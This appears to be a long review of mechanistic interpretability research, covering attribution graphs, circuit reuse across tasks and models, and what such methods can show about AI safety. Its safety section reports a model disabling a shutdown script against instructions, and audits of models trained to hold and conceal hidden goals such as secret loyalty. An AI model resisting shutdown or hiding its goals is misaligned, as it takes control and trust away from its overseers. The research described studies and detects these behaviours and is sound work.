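- The prompt is unusual. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.
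- The question is why the model *didn't* do something. The graph includes only active features, and the answer may be that something kept a feature inactive.
- The output copies an earlier word. The graph then just connects the word to its copy.

The last failure comes from holding attention fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the two mentions of Sally but doesn't show that the model attends to the first one because it follows "Aunt". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model gets its answer from option B but not how it recognised B as correct.

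This is a serious gap. For the name task in GPT-2 small, an attribution graph would probably connect "Mary" to the output but leave out how the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from "John". Researchers found that step with path patching, so the older method is better suited to behaviours like this one.

Researchers can partly get around the problem of inactive features by comparing two prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Activating the features for known answers on the Batkin question made the model name a sport, often chess. Contrary to one prediction, activating the features for unknown names didn't make it decline the Jordan question.

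### Claude as a preschool child

A small study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) shows what a researcher can learn from a single graph. Isaac Kauvar told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku responded that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when it was told it was a graduate student or given no role.

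In the graph, features for "preschool student" activate features for young children, although the prompt never mentions a child or an age. The features for young children activate features for speaking as a child, which strengthen features for "I don't know". When Kauvar turned up just one of the features for speaking as a child and asked Haiku its age, Haiku answered that it was five.

A second, less obvious contributor to "I don't know" is a feature for problems that can't easily be solved. It is active on the square root of 27 even when the model is playing a graduate student, so it isn't enough to prevent an answer by itself. It is inactive on the square root of 25, which the preschool persona does answer, and turning it up on that question made the persona more likely to refuse. The refusal therefore depends on both the persona and how difficult the problem appears.

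One graph can't show whether the model uses the same route for other personas or for questions about history or science. It is also unclear whether the model computes 3√3 and then suppresses it or never computes it, because a graph of what led to "I don't know" could easily omit an answer that the model computed but didn't use. Kauvar would need more prompts and interventions to answer these questions. Anthropic asks readers to treat the findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

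### From one prompt to many

Studying more prompts became easier in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making graphs of open models. According to its PyPI page, the library, *circuit-tracer*, computes a graph, displays it for annotation, and lets users change features to test it. It first supported Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, and later Qwen3-4B. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interactive graphs, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen report that several groups have since built their own versions of the method.

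Most of the computing happens before the first graph is produced. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. After that, the main limit is the time people spend reading graphs. If each graph took one to two hours to read, a hundred prompts would take 100 to 200 hours, and about 25 of the graphs would be satisfying at the researchers' own success rate.

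Automated labelling could reduce those hours, although the system Patel and colleagues tested was too coarse on arithmetic. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes using additional, varied prompts to interpret a graph's features. Its evidence so far covers only short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and the method doesn't explain attention.

An attention head compares a query with a key, so its score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between these features and adds the results to attribution graphs. This addresses the largest gap in the original method but makes the analysis more complex. If 235 features are active at each of two positions, there are more than 55,000 pairs to account for in a single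 head.

Anthropic researchers have also developed simpler tools for reading a model's intermediate states. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. The lens could reveal an intermediate step such as "Texas" but doesn't trace which features produced it.

The diagrams people draw from graphs of similar prompts can agree more than the graphs' individual features do, partly because people choose how to group the features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew much the same diagram for all three. Of the 27 features in the groups they called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

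Transcoders often split one idea into many narrow features, which makes graphs hard to compare automatically. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoders grew. A program that compared graphs feature by feature could classify two prompts as using different mechanisms when they use the same one.

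Interventions can show that groups of features play the same role on different prompts. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", using features for Texas as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model then answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for China produced "Beijing", but the researchers had to make the China features much stronger, which suggests that they fit the mechanism less well.

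Another option is to study the transcoder's own weights, which are the same for every prompt. The direct weight from feature *s* to feature *t* is

V(s→t) = (Σ Dₛ) · Eₜ

where the sum adds up everything *s* writes to the layers before *t*. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights even though the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by giving more weight to pairs that are often active at the same time. That can hide cases where one feature prevents another from becoming active, since such pairs rarely appear together.

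For addition, the researchers avoided most of the interference by considering only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed into features for a sum ending in 5. For most other behaviours, they found the general connections harder to understand than the graph of a single prompt.

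## Whether findings from one circuit carry over

A circuit that took months to work out would be more useful if the findings applied elsewhere. The same components might do the same job in another task, or another model might use the same algorithm. Other researchers might also reuse the method or test new tools on the finished circuit. So far there is fairly good evidence that related models solve a simple task by similar steps, and that some attention heads perform general functions used in several tasks. There is little evidence that a circuit made of whole heads and MLP blocks is specific to its task.

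### The same heads in another task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the parts of the name circuit in a task about coloured objects. Each prompt contains one solved example, then a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the colour of one of them, such as the pencil. They chose this task because they suspected it needs a similar process, in which the model finds an earlier match and then copies one of several candidates.

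GPT-2 small does poorly on the colour task, so the study used GPT-2 medium and first had to find the name circuit in that model. All the types of head were present, but the negative name mover had the opposite effect. In GPT-2 small, such heads lower the score of the right name, whereas head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the score of that name, which helps the model choose the right one.

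The circuits for the two tasks begin and end in much the same way. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The middle step differs: inhibition heads steer the movers' attention away from the wrong name in the name task, while three "content gatherer" heads use information from the question to direct the movers' attention to the right colour in the colour task. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among three colours would give.

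Merullo and colleagues compared the top 2% of heads for each task. The two lists shared 25 heads. Four others (three inhibition heads and the negative mover) mattered only for the names task, and the three content gatherers mattered only for the colours task, so the overlap was 25 of 32 heads, or 78%.

An intervention gives better evidence of reuse than this percentage. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

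This intervention tests how the heads are connected. Researchers couldn't use it to improve the model in practice, because they have to know the answer to know which colours are wrong. Intervening on the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which isn't surprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, mostly, as expected, by making the mover heads pay less attention to the wrong colours. So the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads also works on text quite unlike the sentences in which researchers first found it.

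This evidence comes from only one pair of tasks, chosen because they looked alike. Merullo and colleagues point out that circuits don't always overlap this way, since the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

### A wider job for one head

Wang and colleagues saw that head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowered the score of the correct name, and guessed that this hedged the model's predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function. After "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

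The researchers found support for this in the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 96% of tokens, the head attends most strongly to the token the model is about to predict, at least in a simplified setting where each position carries information about only one token. Copy suppression is the account mentioned earlier that preserved 77% of the head's effect.

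The head therefore improves predictions on ordinary text, and it hurts them in the name task only because copying gives the correct answer there. The label "negative name mover" accurately described the head's effect on names but would have been a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. The wider account also explains part of the backup effect. When researchers remove the name movers, there is less copying to suppress, so the negative heads stop lowering the correct name's score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to the two negative heads.

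### The same algorithm in other models

A model can keep its algorithm while changing the heads that carry it out. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models with 154 copies of each model saved during training. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for names, pronouns, verb agreement and greater-than in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

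Individual attention heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over that role, and performance held steady.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers worked out the name circuit at the end of training and then checked each of its steps at earlier points. For each step they calculated

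share = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating everything that could feed the step)

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They didn't change sharply when heads swapped roles. The same steps appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences. For instance, the smallest model's circuit had no duplicate token heads. Copy suppression heads helped in Pythia because they made the model less likely to output the name that appeared twice.

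This is the best evidence that an algorithm carries over, but Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm for only one of their four tasks, and all the Pythia models have the same design and training data. With a share of 50%, some other mechanism could also be involved, and the researchers were looking for roles they already knew. Labels can carry over more easily than functions. The previous token head whose label Haklay and colleagues found doubtful, for example, was in a Pythia model.

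If circuits carry over between sizes, a small model's circuit should help predict a larger one's. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a mapping from the importance scores of a small model's heads and MLPs to predicted scores for a larger model. They used five tasks from the *MIB* benchmark for training and a sixth for testing. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, circuits predicted from the 1-billion-parameter model had an average CPR of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found by scoring the larger model's components directly and 0.25 for a random mapping. Results were weaker for bigger gaps in size, and much weaker for Qwen-2.5.

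One control tests how much the small model's circuit contributes by scrambling that model's scores. This lowered the result on subtraction from 0.49 to 0.25, so the circuit mattered a great deal there, but on names the result fell only from 0.31 to 0.28. Part of what the mapping learns may be which components of the larger model matter for most tasks.

There is less evidence on separately trained models. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two code models on two programming languages. Both models had circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts in different layers, and the circuits built up differently from layer to layer. With only two models, the comparison can't show whether the training data, the design or chance caused the differences.

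### When the sentence changes

An account of an algorithm should also hold when the wording changes. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives away the drink. Both names then appear twice, as in Wang and colleagues' check, but GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time.

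Oddly, the published circuit did better than the full model:

| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found again for this sentence type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

(The figures are logit differences.) In the last row, the original circuit has a faithfulness of 259% because of how researchers test circuits. They ablate every route outside the circuit, and in the original circuit only the second "John" has a route to the duplicate token heads. In the new sentences the second "Mary" should reach those heads too, but the ablation cuts it off. Unlike the full model, the circuit can't detect that "Mary" is repeated, so it always suppresses "John".

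Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads. The circuit had 10 extra connections for sentences that mention Mary twice and 20 for those that mention her three times, so about 92% and 85% of the connections, respectively, were in the original circuit. The heads carried over well, but the short description of the algorithm didn't, because it can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. They found a partial explanation in head 2.2, which attends more to whichever name came first.

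The results of Rai and colleagues, described earlier, look much less encouraging. They compared seven pairs of versions of the name task in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one version's circuit worked on the other version, and in the seventh, neither circuit did.

The two studies can both be right. Nainani and colleagues added a sentence or two and asked which heads mattered. Rai and colleagues changed more and tested whether a fixed set of connections still reproduced the behaviour. A model could pass the first test but fail the second if it used the same heads throughout but connected them differently.

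### Six tasks and five models

When two tasks share components, the model may be using one algorithm for both, or it may need those components for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) presents a study designed to separate these explanations. The study covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks: names, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

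They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, consisting of the 10% of units with the highest importance scores. The units were heads and MLP blocks in one set of experiments and single neurons in another. The task's circuit, *S*, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit, *Cᵢ*, that belongs to the task's circuit:

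reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

High reuse means the circuit is consistent from one prompt to the next. To find out whether it is also specific to its task, the researchers set it to zero and measured the drop in accuracy, then did the same with the other five tasks' circuits:

specificity gap for task A = (drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

If the gap is near zero, removing a different task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the right one.

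They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it alters the gradient calculation so that no credit goes missing between layers. Reuse figures in the table are medians, and gaps are averages in percentage points of accuracy:

| Measure | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
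|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are specific but include very little of what the model uses on any one prompt. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons but were reused slightly more.

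### One comparison in detail

In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG finds exactly the same circuit of heads and MLP blocks for two tasks that seem unrelated. The name task is to identify who received a drink, and the Boolean logic task is to determine whether "true and (false or true)" is true.

The model has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, for a total of 234 components, so the top 10% is 24. For an average name prompt, the top 10% includes about 22 MLP blocks and 2 heads. For an average Boolean prompt, it includes about 21 MLP blocks and 3 heads. Li and Subramani then keep only the components that appear in at least half of a task's prompts. This leaves about 22 components for each task, all but one of them MLP blocks, and the two lists match. If a prompt's circuit includes all 22, its reuse is 22/24, or 92%.

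Removing "the name circuit" is then the same operation as removing "the Boolean circuit", so both have the same effect on the name task.

This result comes partly from the choice of units. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and the circuit has room for only 24 components, so a method that ranks MLP blocks highly will select nearly all of them for any task. Each block has 9,216 neurons, and two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. At the neuron level, the name circuit in this model has about 1,800 neurons and shares an average of only 76 with each other task's circuit.

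Those neurons don't explain the name task either. Removing the name task's neuron circuit left accuracy on names unchanged, which made it the only exception to the pattern of task-specific neuron circuits. A similar experiment with autoencoder features suggests why. The features that recur across name prompts seem to represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the correct name vary by prompt.

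### What this does to the earlier evidence

These results weaken any argument that infers a shared algorithm from shared components alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, which often means that a head is idle. Another attended to the digits in the addition task and to the names in the name task, which looks like a general mechanism for finding the relevant words.

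Merullo and colleagues' finding that circuits for different tasks share attention heads is better supported than their figure of 78% overlap. They compared only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks can't have produced the overlap, and they tested what the shared heads do by changing them. But they didn't check whether unrelated tasks need the same heads, so some of the 25 shared heads may be as general as the three heads in Llama.

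Even components found in only one task's circuit usually mattered to other tasks. Li and Subramani removed each task's exclusive components, counting only those that appeared in the circuit for every one of its prompts. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

Another reason for caution is that a group of neurons can have a similar effect on new questions without explaining how the model answers them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their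 values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly vary between questions. The neurons supplied a near-constant signal that the model needs, and apparently no information about any particular capital.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Three small models answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" when Yavuz patched in 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is. Across the questions tested, such groups of neurons shifted the answer to their own question by 1.5 to 1.9 times the model's original margin, and the answers to other questions by only 0.1 to 0.2 times. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, but its results are consistent with Li and Subramani's view that groups of neurons can be quite specific.

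### Two methods, two circuits

A circuit can carry over only if researchers can agree on what it is. In Li and Subramani's experiments, switching the method used to find a circuit changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. For the same task and model, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

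This comparison doesn't hold for neurons. At the neuron level, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.16, while circuits for different tasks had almost nothing in common, except those for the two sets of science questions.

The methods also selected different components. EAP-IG favoured MLP blocks, especially in Gemma, and drew more on early layers. This difference doesn't show whether either method is right. But if one team studies a task with EAP-IG and another studies a second task with RelP, they could report two separate mechanisms when most of the difference comes from their methods. Comparisons across tasks or models are safer when they use one method throughout, as Tigges and colleagues did, and safer still when a second method gives the same result.

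### Old circuits as test cases

Methods have carried over more widely than findings. Researchers used path patching, developed for GPT-2 small, to study the colour task in GPT-2 medium and the name task in Pythia. They also used the name and greater-than circuits, which had been identified by hand, to test ACDC and edge attribution patching. Newer work still relies on the same few tasks. Shao and colleagues used all six tasks in the *MIB* benchmark, including the name task, and Li and Subramani took four of their six tasks from it. Franco and colleagues cite 14 earlier works when calling the name task "a canonical benchmark".

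Testing automated tools on circuits already found by hand lets researchers compare methods, and a tool that can't find a well-studied circuit probably won't find an unknown one. But the published circuits are incomplete, so a tool scores lower if it finds a real component they left out. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that the usual criteria also favour a single, minimal explanation. A method that found a second, equally good circuit could easily score worse than one that repeated the first. And when the tool being tested is a language model, it may reproduce the published answer from its training data.

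The tasks also resemble one another. Most have a one-token answer and a closely matched comparison prompt. In many, the answer already appears in the prompt, so the model produces it largely through attention heads that copy. A method tuned to such tasks might do badly on a behaviour that spans several paragraphs. Neither Tigges and colleagues nor Li and Subramani studied behaviours that long, and both groups warn that harder tasks may show different patterns.

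The evidence that findings carry over has the same weakness, because Merullo, McDougall, Tigges, Nainani and their colleagues all began with the name circuit or one of its heads. Their results are closer to four studies of one case than to four independent cases. For a stronger test, researchers could start from several unrelated circuits and choose comparison tasks without regard to whether they look alike, as Li and Subramani did. They could then intervene on individual heads, as Merullo and colleagues did, to see whether the shared parts have the same function in each task.

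## What each kind of account can show about safety

Whether a circuit study or a catalogue of features helps with safety depends on the claim someone wants to make. An engineer who has caught a model adding a security flaw to some code needs to know why it did so in that one case. A company deciding whether to release the model would like to know that nothing inside it would ever make it do this on purpose, which is a claim about the whole model and every situation it might meet.

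Most safety claims about a model's internals take one of four forms:

| Claim | Logical form | Depth it needs | Breadth it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This behaviour arises this way on these inputs | For every input in a stated set, mechanism *m* produces the behaviour | A causal account that holds up under intervention | The stated set of inputs |
| A mechanism of this kind is present | There is at least one *m* of kind *K* | Enough to show that *m* really is of kind *K* | Enough to find *m* |
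| No such mechanism exists | There is no *m* of kind *K* | Enough to recognise *K* in any form it could take | Every part of the model, and every combination of parts that could form a *K* |
| The model will stay safe on new inputs | For every input it could meet, what it does is safe | An account of how its behaviour depends on the input | All those inputs, including the tools and text around the model |

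One confirmed example is enough to show that a mechanism is present, but showing that it is absent takes far more work because researchers have to rule out every place and form in which it could exist.

### Explaining a behaviour people have already seen

Current methods are best at explaining known behaviours. In November 2025 Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they plan to do harm. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when the user first announced a harmful purpose.

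The researchers traced the drop to attention. Harm-detection features interact with refusal features, and together they stop certain heads from attending to the correct option. Turning down a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, raising the number of correct answers from about 62 to about 120. That leaves nine questions that this account doesn't explain.

Supporting this claim required studying the mechanism in detail and testing it on more than one question. A catalogue would have listed the harm features and the refusal features without showing that they interact, while a close study of one question would have found the interaction but not how often it caused the behavior. The result covers only one model and one format, and a model that withholds information in a long conversation might do so through a different mechanism.

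Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement that Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, describes an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a command-line environment and learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

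When the researchers read the written reasoning of the model that resisted shutdown, it seemed confused about which of two conflicting instructions came first, although its behavior looked like self-preservation. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the new wording, so the explanation doesn't apply to every model.

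### Showing that a mechanism is present

Researchers looking for a mechanism need breadth to find a candidate and depth to check it. The check is easy to skip. Olah gives an example from image models, which usually contain a detector for dog heads. The layer before that detector has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe (a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations) trained on this earlier layer will predict dog heads very well by combining the three, so researchers may report a dog-head detector in a layer that doesn't have one.

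Someone who trains a probe for deception could make the same mistake with worse consequences. The probe might respond to fiction about liars, or to topics people often lie about, and still do well on the examples used to test it. Changing the activations and watching what the model does is a better test, provided the researchers also make comparable changes elsewhere in the model. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are often barely specific to their tasks, so removing a supposed deception circuit could reduce deception just by damaging the model.

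Researchers also need to agree on what counts as an example of strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that nobody has examples in which researchers can be reasonably confident that a model is strategically deceptive. A model that states something false may be mistaken or playing a role it was given. Without confirmed cases, researchers can't measure how often a detector would catch real strategic deception, and its score on invented cases may be weak evidence of how often it would.

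### An invented scan of a million components

The following illustration uses made-up numbers to show how broad and detailed work depend on each other. Suppose a model has one million components, and 100 of them contribute to some dangerous behaviour. An automated scan checks every component. It flags 95% of the relevant ones, and it also wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

true flags = 0.95 × 100 = 95

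false flags = 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995

About 1 flag in 527 is correct. A researcher who spent an hour on each flag would need about 25 working years to check the whole list.

A closer test makes the list usable. Suppose researchers ablate each flagged component and check whether the behaviour changes. This second test keeps 95% of the relevant components that reach it, and wrongly keeps 1 in 1,000 of the others:

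| Stage | Relevant components | Irrelevant components | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the scan | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| After the closer test | 90 | 50 | 64% |

At an hour each, the remaining 140 components would take one person three or four weeks. That count assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both respond to the same irrelevant property, the closer test will remove far fewer false flags.

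The closer test can't recover the five components the scan missed, and it loses about five more. A circuit study might recover some of them. Researchers who work out what a confirmed component does can trace where its input comes from, as Wang and colleagues did when they worked backwards from the name movers. This may lead them to components the scan overlooked, but not to a relevant component that belongs to a separate mechanism.

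Suppose that 20 of the 100 relevant components form one circuit, and that someone explains this circuit perfectly. With that explanation, we would know the role of all 20 and could predict what happens when any of them changes. But it wouldn't show us what the other 80 relevant components do, or even that they exist. The remaining 999,900 components could also contain other kinds of dangers.

The perfect account can still be used to check the scan, because it identifies 20 components that are certain to be relevant. If the scan flagged 19 of them, that would give the 95% estimate some support. But with only 20 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. The other 80 components may also be harder to detect, particularly if researchers chose this circuit because it was easy to find.

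A scan that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, the scan would miss it 5% of the time, and closer study has cleared every flagged component. The chance that the mechanism is there falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

But the scan may be unable to detect some kinds of mechanism. If there is a 20% chance that the mechanism in question is one of these, the overall miss rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%, and the chance that the mechanism is present despite a clean scan is 2.6%. Improving the scan to catch 99.9% of the mechanisms it can detect only lowers this chance to 2.2%. Researchers would then learn more from a different method, or from a detailed study that shows them what else to look for.

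### Ruling out dangers by listing every feature

In 2023 Olah described a way to avoid relying on scans for particular dangers. He wanted research to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which has the form

for every input *x*, the model does not deliberately lie on *x*

Machine learning developers seldom deal with claims of this kind. They usually measure average performance on inputs like the ones they have collected, whereas this claim concerns the worst case on inputs nobody has seen. The claim is a little easier to establish if it covers only deliberate lies, though Olah said it was very unclear how to define those.

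Researchers can't test a model on every possible input, but the model has a finite number of parts. If they could solve superposition and make their methods work on large models, they might obtain a complete list of its features. They could then check whether any features, or any circuits built from them, would let the model lie deliberately. If they found none, they could rule out deliberate lying even on inputs they had never tried. The list might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

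*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique published a few months later, argues that this plan, often called enumerative safety, can't succeed. A feature isn't dangerous in itself. One that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to a model that warns people about guns. Worrying abilities are also made of ordinary parts. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, may consist of features for the date, its location and what its users need, all of which a useful assistant should have. The critique concludes that a system could deceive people even if none of its parts looked dangerous.

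This is a strong objection to checking features one at a time. It is weaker against Olah's proposal if the list also covers circuits, since a circuit describes how features combine. But there are a great many combinations to check. The largest dictionary Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which can form about 450 trillion pairs and many more groups of three or more. Most pairs hardly interact, and Olah hoped that features would fall into families that people could understand together. Researchers would still have to show that the combinations they skipped were harmless.

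The list also has to be complete, and existing dictionaries lose a lot of information even at a single layer. Studying circuits of features requires autoencoders at several layers at once, and Bushnaq pointed out in 2024 that this could lose even more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the approximation error shows no signs of going away, and that larger dictionaries keep capturing concepts that smaller ones left in the error.

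Another of the critique's objections may now be weaker. The objection was that "feature" had no agreed definition, and that if any direction in activation space might be a feature, there are far too many to check. If Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire are right that most neurons in recent models have one main function, researchers could list neurons instead, and a model has a definite number of those. But a list of neurons wouldn't solve the problem of combinations. It might also be incomplete, because a neuron's main function leaves out its rare uses, which a dangerous mechanism could depend on.

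Part of a model's method can also lie outside the model. The critique gives the example of a system that follows recipes from a book, where the weights encode how to use the book but not the recipes. Similarly, an AI agent can read web pages, run programs and keep notes, so even a complete list of its features would omit part of what determines its actions.

### Staying safe on new inputs

Even if researchers established that a model currently contains no mechanism for planning to deceive anyone, it might still deceive people later. The critique quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot. The robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, because it has never needed one, but it would do something if it found itself there. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power might have no plan to do so and still take the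 chance if one came. Researchers would need to know what plans the model could form, as well as which ones it has.

Even a model that passes a large number of tests may fail many times in use. If it passes one million independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million. A billion uses could then still produce up to about 3,000 failures. This bound applies only if those uses resemble the tests, and people who are trying to break a model will look for inputs unlike the tests.

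Detailed knowledge of a circuit can help researchers choose better tests. Gao and colleagues used their sparse bracket circuit to predict that the model would fail on long lists, a failure that ordinary test cases might have missed. But their account concerned one behaviour in a model built to be easy to interpret, and they couldn't have used it to predict failures with other causes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for much more. Developers now discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could look inside models, Amodei writes, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. This claim covers every input, so it would need something like the complete account Olah had in mind. The evidence from small models is discouraging, since even for one-layer transformers, the shortest proofs by Gross and colleagues guaranteed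 far lower accuracy than the models actually had.

The DeepMind statement gives a reason to expect this difficulty in large models too. It suggests that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also affect performance. It also suggests that interpretability has succeeded so far by concentrating on the legible part. Understanding that part is often enough to explain something a model has done, but it may not be enough to guarantee how the model will behave on new inputs, because an obscure rule could change its response to an unusual one.

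### Auditing models with a planted secret

Researchers can practise finding dangerous mechanisms by planting them in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then had other researchers who didn't know the goal try to find it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that describes this kind of audit, groups the techniques into searches of the training data, black-box methods that question the model, and white-box methods that examine its weights or activations.

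The DeepMind statement lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. It also describes a weakness in the game. The auditors had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. If a goal emerged by accident during training, the data might contain no such documents.

A game with one model can't show how well a technique works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way.

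At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers trained them not to, using two methods. One rewarded evasive answers, and a tougher one also penalised confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools:

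| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
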